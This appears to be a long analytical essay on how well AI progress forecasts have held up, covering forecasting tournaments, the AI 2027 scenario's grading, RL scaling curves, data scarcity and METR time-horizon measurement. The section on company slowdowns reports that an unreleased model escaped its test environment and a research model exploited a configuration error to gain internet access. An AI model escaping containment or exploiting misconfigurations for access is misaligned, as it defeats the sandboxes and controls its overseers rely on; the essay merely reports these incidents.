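By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists as the largest surprise that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%. AI also scored higher than the forecasters expected on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

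| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On the logarithmic score, the experts beat the superforecasters by about 4.2 over the four questions. If the questions were independent, a reader who started with no preference between the groups would now give odds of roughly 65 to 1 that the experts had the better probabilities. But all four questions depend on how fast language models improved, so they are equivalent to far fewer than four separate tests. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

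The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Assuming that forecasters generally underestimate technology would have improved their AI forecasts but made their green technology forecasts worse.

Individual forecasters in the XPT failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts did considerably better than a typical individual, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but none that it beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Extending the trend will do well on such questions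 even if people are good at spotting exceptions. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence available for testing corrections, and it gives no reason to expect one person's judgement to beat a trend line.

Later surveys had mixed results. Respondents to the survey Epoch AI reviewed made their end-of-2025 forecasts around the start of that year.

| Measure | Value given at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
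|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The survey's forecasters predicted benchmark scores fairly well but underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because they were given an outdated baseline. The $4.7 billion baseline relied on OpenAI's figure from August 2024, and by December the total was nearer $6.4 billion. If forecasters multiplied this baseline by an expected growth rate, its being out of date explains about half of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale, and revenue growing by a factor of 4.8 instead of the expected 3.4 explains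 the rest. A correction based on the growth error alone would be much smaller than one based on the whole shortfall.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, reported on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. She noted that people usually expect the opposite mistake. Lowering her revenue forecast to account for benchmarks overstating how useful AI is would have made the error larger.

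The experts on the LEAP panel also underestimated progress on a benchmark. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025 about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and reach 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier systems had collectively solved three. The forecast was still too low, but two more solved problems are weak evidence that ability advanced by four years' worth of expected progress.

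In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, against a baseline of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anthropic had announced the system in early April, so the panel's baseline was out of date when the survey began, and it would be unfair to treat the result as eight months of progress in three weeks.

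The forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December nevertheless implies one doubling about every seven months, the old average pace. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would reach 6.4 hours by then. The gap between forecast and trend is larger for a higher target. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. From 3.1 hours in May 2026, the trend would reach eight hours in late 2026 at the faster pace and early 2027 at the slower one. The experts were predicting a large slowdown from either pace, whether or not they thought of it as a correction.

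That comparison could become a test if METR can measure such a horizon. The existing results mostly test unaided judgement, since nobody showed the panellists a model's distribution, asked them to adjust it, and scored both versions. A panellist who never worked out the trend wasn't correcting it, even if one treats the trend as a model after the fact. An organiser could give the model's output to a random half of a panel and ask everyone the same questions. This would show whether the panellists improve on the model and whether seeing its output helps them.

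ForecastBench already contains a similar comparison. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's published data, reports that one entry answers prediction-market questions by repeating the market price on the day the forecasts are due. If forecasters start from the price and their adjustments add information, they should score better than this entry. A published AI model could serve as the baseline in place of the price.

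Capping probabilities at a maximum and minimum is a simple correction with some support from live contests. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's contests for forecasting programs, cites an autumn 2025 survey in which capping was the practice most strongly associated with better results among the winners, with a correlation of 0.48. Under a logarithmic score, a program that gives 99.9% to something that doesn't happen loses 6.9, but it loses only 3.0 if a cap holds it to 95%. The correlation doesn't prove that the caps helped, because developers who use them may be more careful in other ways too. The contests also only covered events that resolved within months. Still, the result is some evidence for corrections that reduce overconfidence, such as mixing a model with a fallback.

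### Grading AI 2027 and rescaling its dates

The AI 2027 scenario gives dates for many intermediate developments, so its forecasters can compare it with events before any milestone arrives. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The method is to write a detailed scenario, wait, estimate how fast reality is moving along it, and then stretch or shrink the remaining time to match. If $t_0$ is the start of the scenario, $t_s$ the date it gives for an event and $r$ the relative pace, the rescaled date is

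$$t = t_0 + \frac{t_s - t_0}{r}$$

In the scenario, coding is fully automated at the start of 2027 and superintelligence follows at the end of that year, 21 and 33 months after April 2025.

| Pace relative to AI 2027 | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

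In August 2026 the group put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them. Kokotajlo used 75%, which put the Automated Coder in mid-2027 and was his reason for shifting his forecast by one month. He noted that a pace of 60% would put the Automated Coder in early 2028.

The 65% figure came from averaging the predictions within categories first. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had grown nearly as fast as in the scenario. The group preferred to give compute less weight, since most of its uncertainty is about what a given amount of compute can achieve. This is sensible, but the choice of average moves the forecast date for automated coding by several months.

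The increase since the first grading doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up, because in August the group dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these was a clear miss, since the scenario predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified and the best system reached 74.5%. The group's largest error was on public attention to AI, but it wondered whether it had chosen the right measure, since the survey it used showed no increase. Another forecaster suggested that public attention shouldn't count because it has no effect on the speed of AI development. He may be right, but leaving it out after seeing the result would raise the estimated pace and bring the forecast dates closer.

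The scenario's grade for the time horizon depended on which version of its trajectory was used. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph the group had originally shared, which contained an error. By the end of 2026, the April 2025 model's trajectory reaches about three working weeks, while one that the group drew with its newer model to represent the same scenario reaches about a year.

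The grade for AI's contribution to research was also low because the AI Futures Project had overestimated this contribution in early 2025, before METR published its study of programmers. The project explained that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a quantity will rise from 10 to 20 in a year, but it actually rises from 5 to 10. It doubled as predicted, but measured against the original numbers it made no progress, because it ended at the value the forecaster thought it had started from. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters said that this kind of revision was the main reason for the category's 17%.

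Other readers graded the scenario differently. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found progress only about a month behind it. One of FutureSearch's forecasters was struck by how much had come true by April 2026, but he pointed out that a story is hard to score. In the scenario, the government sidelines "AI safety sympathizers" in 2027. FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, a move that a federal judge blocked. Some graders would say the prediction came true early, while others would say this was a different event.

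Rescaling also assumes that the ratio stays constant. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it used its model to adjust the dates. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the adjustment moved takeoff from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's mid-2027 date in August matches the simple formula's result without this adjustment. With the adjustment, his date might have agreed better or worse with those from his other methods, depending on how he set the model's parameters.

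This evidence bears only indirectly on Lifland's 2025 correction. The central trajectory behind the scenario has a Superhuman Coder arriving in March 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace it would arrive around March 2028, and at 75% in late 2027. Both dates are nearer to his old model's December 2028 than to his corrected 2030. Rescaling the scenario therefore favours the old model, although comparison with his later model favours the correction. Until a Superhuman Coder arrives, whether the correction seems right depends on which of these comparisons one trusts.

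### When the companies slow down

On 16 August 2026, the AI Futures Project made its forecasts conditional on the fastest feasible progress. Two days later, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company expects to need more pauses as the technology develops, according to *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad.

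The second pause lasted only 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the training it had stopped, reinforcement learning, resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI first tightened security and cut off internet access. Outside evaluators who had found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems had not verified its repairs.

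Anthropic's delay was still in force in early December. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company postponed the start of pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security work was not far enough along by January. Smaller research projects continued, and he expected them to make up some of the lost time.

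These pauses can have had only a modest effect on the scenario's grade so far. If all AI progress had stopped for 11 days, the lost time would be less than 2% of the period since April 2025, and a six-week stop would be about 7%. The real effects are probably smaller, because other laboratories kept working and research continued inside the two companies. Both effects are well within the uncertainty of the grade, which ranges from 70% to 90%.

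The milestone forecasts are difficult to score in principle because they assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible. If progress is slower, a strict scorer would declare the forecast void, so a single voluntary pause could prevent anyone from ever scoring the August forecasts. A more practical scorer would estimate when the milestone would have arrived without the pauses and use that date, but no one can observe it.

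The estimated delay can determine which forecast scores better. Suppose an Automated Coder arrives in March 2030, after pauses that delayed it by anywhere from one to four months in total. If the delay was one month, it would have arrived after January 2030 even without the pauses, and Halstead's correction gains 0.288 on the January 2030 question. If the delay was four months, it would have arrived before the deadline, and the correction loses 0.154. Forecasters who expected early dates will be tempted to choose the four-month estimate.

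People may also disagree about which delays count as restraint. OpenAI used its September pause to fix weaknesses that allowed agents to escape. If a laboratory can't safely run its next system until it fixes such weaknesses, the fixes are arguably part of building the system, and a forecast of feasible progress should already include them. Amodei's delay looks more like a choice, although he also gave safeguards as the reason. Halstead suggests that a lack of trustworthiness could hold back the Automated Coder, which makes restraint harder to distinguish from technical work because the same repairs might remove a technical bottleneck.

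Forecasters could settle much of this now by publishing which pauses count and who will estimate their effect. They could also publish a second distribution for when the milestone will actually be reached, including any effects of pauses and politics. That forecast could be scored without estimating what would have happened otherwise, and comparing it with the conditional forecast would show how much delay each forecaster expects from restraint.

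## How unknown training dynamics limit any correction

A forecaster has to know what has been producing a trend in order to correct it. Suppose she expects laboratories to run short of human-written text in 2028. If time horizons have been rising because laboratories train larger models on more text, the shortage will remove a main source of growth and justify a long delay in her forecast. If they have been rising because models practise on programming problems that a computer can mark, the shortage will hardly matter. The past horizons are the same in both cases, so she can't use them to tell which correction is right.

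The right correction depends on training dynamics, meaning how a system's abilities change during training in response to data, objective, compute and method. Researchers can study these dynamics in experiments but can't yet predict them reliably for systems more advanced than today's.

### Two accounts of the faster growth

Time horizons doubled every 207 days on average between 2019 and early 2025. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for systems released since 2024, and forecasters have since used figures closer to four months. Future progress would look very different depending on which of two explanations for the speed-up is right.

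One unmodelled factor is a temporary boost from reinforcement learning (RL), a training stage in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Laboratories once used little compute for this stage. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that RL for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training, and that OpenAI's RL compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Starting from 3.75%, RL compute has to grow only 27-fold to equal pre-training. After that, it can't grow much faster than total training compute, so the boost should fade.

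The other explanation is that growth keeps accelerating because each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. The faster pace since 2024 would then be the start of an upward bend.

Kokotajlo leaned towards the RL explanation in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), for two reasons. Other benchmarks had sped up too, which the theory of ever-easier doublings does not explain because it concerns only the time horizon. The growth in RL spending began at the right time to explain the change. He expected the pace to fall back towards its long-run average as RL came to dominate training compute, but thought it plausible, though unlikely, that the acceleration from ever-easier doublings had begun.

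Past horizons can't easily settle the question. The table compares two invented curves, counting doublings since January 2022. One switches from seven-month to four-month doublings in January 2024. On the other, the first doubling takes 7.8 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Date | Sudden change of pace | Steady acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
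| January 2025 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| January 2026 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| May 2026 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

The curves never differ by more than about 0.6 doublings, or a factor of 1.5 in the horizon, which a few noisy measurements could easily hide. Their forecasts differ much more. Going from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026 to one working month requires 5.75 doublings. These take 40 months if the doubling time immediately returns to seven months, 23 months if it stays at four, and 12 months if the steady acceleration continues. The 17-month gap between the first two forecasts is about as long as Lifland's whole correction for the Automated Coder in December 2025.

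### What the 2026 results add

A blog post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, also predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown has not yet appeared on tasks that a program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update still shows exponential improvement on some capabilities.

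METR also spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Kokotajlo had expected progress to slow after that earlier period, because he thought RL was giving it a temporary boost, but progress sped up.

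METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. AI assistance can hide a decline in another source of progress. Suppose the horizon grows by 3 doublings a year, of which 1.7 come from older sources of progress and 1.3 from the expansion of RL. If the RL contribution disappears while AI assistance raises the rest by 75%, the pace is still about 3. A forecaster watching only the trend would think nothing had changed, and might later correct for AI assistance that the trend already included.

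Evidence from messier work suggests the opposite. In METR's November tests, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the length of real research tasks AI completes at 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. The two kinds of evidence are compatible if RL mainly improves work that a program can grade. In that case, an Automated Coder might be near while AI that can choose good research directions is much further off, and applying the same correction to both dates would be wrong.

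### Returns to reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to find out how RL gains depend on compute. They spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time (time on AI chips) training models, mostly on mathematics problems, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out problems that a model solved:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is RL compute, $R_0$ the starting success rate and $A$ the ceiling. The model achieves half its possible gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B = 2$, it achieves 80% of the gain after one doubling of compute beyond $C_{\text{mid}}$, 94% after two and 98.5% after three.

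For stable training recipes, the early part of a run predicted the rest well. In the largest experiment, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. This supports the idea that gains from RL diminish, at least for a fixed model, recipe and set of problems.

But laboratories keep changing all three, which moves the ceiling. Calculating one layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model overtook a smaller one while using a sixth of the RL compute. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings in long ones. The industry's trend combines many such curves, each starting when someone found a better training recipe, and forecasters can't tell from any one curve when the next improvement will come.

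The early part of a training run may not show which curve its later gains will follow. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared an S-shaped curve with one that gains the same amount from every doubling of compute and never levels off. Both fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly. The researchers then extended two runs to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. The model trained on 48,000 mathematics problems stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, but the model trained with 5,000 additional coding problems levelled off, following the S-shaped curve. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

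METR gives a similar reason for not fitting an S-shaped curve to time horizons. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. If an exponential would put the current horizon at 3.1 hours, the corresponding S-curve gives 2.95 hours with a ceiling of 62 hours and 3.07 hours with a ceiling of 310 hours. The two curves differ today by only about seven minutes, but the lower ceiling would make a one-month horizon impossible.

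### Replacing scarce data

For pre-training, there is a standard equation for the effect of data. As Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, write it, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, is

$$\mathcal{L}(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters, $d$ is the amount of data and the other symbols are constants. If $d$ stops growing, the last term stays where it is, and a larger model can't bring the loss below $\epsilon + \eta/d^{\kappa}$.

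Laboratories can try to keep $d$ growing by adding synthetic data, which AI systems produce. In the simplest case, $d = d_h + s\,d_s$, where $d_h$ is human data, $d_s$ is synthetic data and $s$ is the value of a synthetic word relative to a human one. To double the effective supply, a laboratory needs two synthetic words per human word if $s$ is 0.5, and 20 if it is 0.05. A forecaster who corrects for a data shortage is therefore guessing the value of $s$, knowingly or not.

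Synthetic data is easiest to produce where a computer can check it. A model attempts a problem many times, and the laboratory keeps the correct solutions. Cheng and colleagues used this method to collect 40,000 mathematical solutions from one model, then trained two others on them. Qwen, which belonged to the same family as the model that wrote the solutions, improved on some tests of knowledge and planning but got worse in many other areas. Gemma got worse across the tests outside mathematics. So $s$ depends on the model and the subject, and it can be negative for some abilities.

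In RL, a training problem stops being useful once the model has mastered it, because when every attempt earns the same reward, training has no basis for reinforcing one attempt over another. Khatri and colleagues got better final results by dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. As models improve, laboratories need harder problems with answers they can still check.

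AI developers may find other sources of data. Kokotajlo suggests that learning from all the AI agents in use could make up for the large amount of data that current methods need. METR saw no sign that data, compute or algorithms would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but said that it had no confidence in this conclusion. All of this is compatible with Lifland's guess that data will delay progress a little, but it would also be compatible with a guess of a much larger delay.

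### From training loss to useful abilities

Even a perfect prediction of the loss wouldn't be enough to forecast what a system can do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or jumped.

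The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. Performance on a common-sense quiz went up and down with scale in one study but followed a clean trend in another, and the two studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which of two training sets seemed better for a task.

Other researchers have found performance more predictable. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute with a simple power law, if the ratio of data to model size stays fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to extrapolate from a model's past results, and reduces the average error on 66 tasks from 3.56% to 1.99%. Some of the unpredictability therefore comes from poor forecasting methods.

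However, the good results tend to need stable conditions. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper relies on evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss, and warns that changing the data breaks this link. Laboratories frequently change their data. They also change their post-training methods. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that such changes can greatly alter task performance without additional pre-training compute.

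The time horizon avoids part of this problem by combining many tasks, so irregularities on individual tasks partly cancel out. This may be why its past trend looks so regular. The irregularities cancel less near the top of the range, where only a few hard tasks still separate the best systems.

### Abrupt gains

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. One explanation is that the metric makes gradual improvement look like a jump. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time.

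On this view, a forecaster should track success on single steps. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, halving the error rate roughly doubles the system's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. A smoothly falling error rate would then produce a smoothly growing time horizon. But an employer who wants a working program cares about the whole task, so the jump in whole-task success matters even if a different metric would remove it.

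A change of metric doesn't explain every case. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite later work in which some sudden improvements remained. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest one way they could happen, which is that RL makes a rare but successful strategy common. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, an ordinary test with one attempt will almost always miss this ability. With 1,024 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

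$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1024} \approx 64\%$$

On a planning task called BoxNet, RL raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Forecasters might therefore anticipate some jumps by testing models with many attempts. But this method is unreliable, because RL can also suppress strategies. The trained models often did better with one attempt and worse with 1,024, especially in mathematics. And 12.7% of the trained Qwen model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. Those strategies could have been new or just too rare to appear in 16 attempts.

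### Methods that do not exist yet

Kokotajlo took two supposed limits of current AI seriously. One is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills during use, as an employee does. The other is data efficiency, since current systems may need far more examples than people do to learn something. He thought human-level performance on either might be only a few years away, though he was unsure. He also doubted that automating AI research requires them. Large stores of notes, regular retraining and quickly built practice problems might substitute for continual learning.

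A forecaster could represent new methods as a yearly chance that one arrives and changes the pace of progress. Suppose that chance is 20% and a new method would double the pace. At the current pace, a one-month horizon is 23 months away, and the chance that a new method arrives before then is about 35%. With a yearly chance of 5%, this falls to 9%, and with a yearly chance of 50%, it rises to 74%.

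History provides little evidence about which figure to use. If the expansion of RL was the only such change in the six years from 2019 to 2025, and such changes arrive at random with a constant average frequency, a 90% confidence interval for that frequency runs from about one per century to four every five years. An expert may have good reasons for a narrower range, but those reasons have to come from knowledge of current research rather than from counting past breakthroughs.

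### Why a larger panel does not settle it

Consulting more people helps most when their errors are unrelated. Suppose each of $n$ experts makes an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two experts' errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the error in their average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \rho\,\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

Adding experts shrinks only the second term, so the variance can't fall below $\rho\sigma^2$. The table gives the standard deviation of the average when each expert's standard deviation is two years.

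| Number of experts | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 0.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 100 | 0.2 years | 1.4 years |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.4 years |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of even a very large panel is no more accurate than the average of two independent experts. The experts' disagreement doesn't reveal the shared error, because that error moves all their answers together. At a correlation of 0.9, their answers have a standard deviation of only 0.6 years around the panel's average, but the error in that average has a standard deviation of 1.9 years, even for a huge panel. A forecaster who takes the panel's agreement as a sign of accuracy will give the correction far too narrow an uncertainty range.

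AI forecasters are likely to make related errors because they read the same papers, extrapolate the same time horizons and talk to each other. METR's study of Anthropic is a recent example. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. METR's central estimate was about 2, so both had underestimated the acceleration.

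Outside experts also lack much of the evidence. METR's agreement let Anthropic remove confidential information from the published report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. The redactions included the analysis of what might hold progress back, which someone correcting for a data or compute shortage would want. And when laboratories adopt a new training method, nobody yet has a record of forecasting progress under it, so a panel can't use past accuracy to identify the people who understand it best and give them more weight.

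### What insiders and small experiments can narrow

Access to a laboratory reduces some of this uncertainty. An earlier estimate in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. As Zvi points out, an outsider who saw only public systems could have argued that there had been one sudden improvement rather than a lasting change of pace.

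Inside information is less useful for predicting the future. METR's understanding of what might hold Anthropic back changed several times during the study. Insiders' impressions can also be far off. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees had given them little thought and faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

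Outsiders can produce some evidence themselves by running small experiments. Lourie and colleagues showed in 2026 that poor tuning was the main reason many researchers had found small models too erratic to reveal general laws. When they tried only four or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no reliable law. With 256, a law fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters predicted the loss of models up to eight times larger. They then used small models to work out where to place one component of a language model, reaching an answer that had once taken the field nearly three years to find. These results count against the claim that nobody can learn about large systems without building them.

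The method is better at comparing designs than at predicting results far beyond the data. When the researchers repeated the fit with different samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data and then spread apart, mainly because each sample gave a different estimate of the lowest possible loss. Other successful tests also extrapolate over limited ranges. The long RL runs in both studies checked predictions over a doubling of compute or slightly more, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests predictions over an 18-fold increase. By comparison, effective compute would grow about 140-fold in 23 months at the initial growth rate in METR's small causal model. Much of that growth would come from better methods, while these experiments keep the method fixed.

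### The limit of measurement

The time horizon could eventually show which explanation for the faster growth is right, but only if METR can keep measuring it. METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable for the tasks it was using before November 2026. The January revision had raised the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) still described the suite as nearly saturated. Once a system solves almost every task, its horizon depends largely on its few failures, so one faulty task can change the result substantially.

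The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Calibrating 30 tasks that each take a working month, with three people attempting every task, would take about 15,000 hours, or seven and a half working years. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would more or less give up measuring horizons by 2027, which could leave forecasters unable to tell steady growth from an explosion.

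The scale may also distort the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In that analysis, difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The scale may therefore account for some of the fast growth while the best systems were crossing that range. It can't explain why growth stayed fast afterwards, since o3 had already reached 110 minutes in early 2025.

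Human completion times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reports that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error in completion times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the current pace.

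One bias that ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test could also affect the doubling time. If METR's more skilled workers did the longer tasks, their times understate how long those tasks would take the people who did the short ones. The measured horizons of the best systems would then be too low, and the true trend would be faster than measured.
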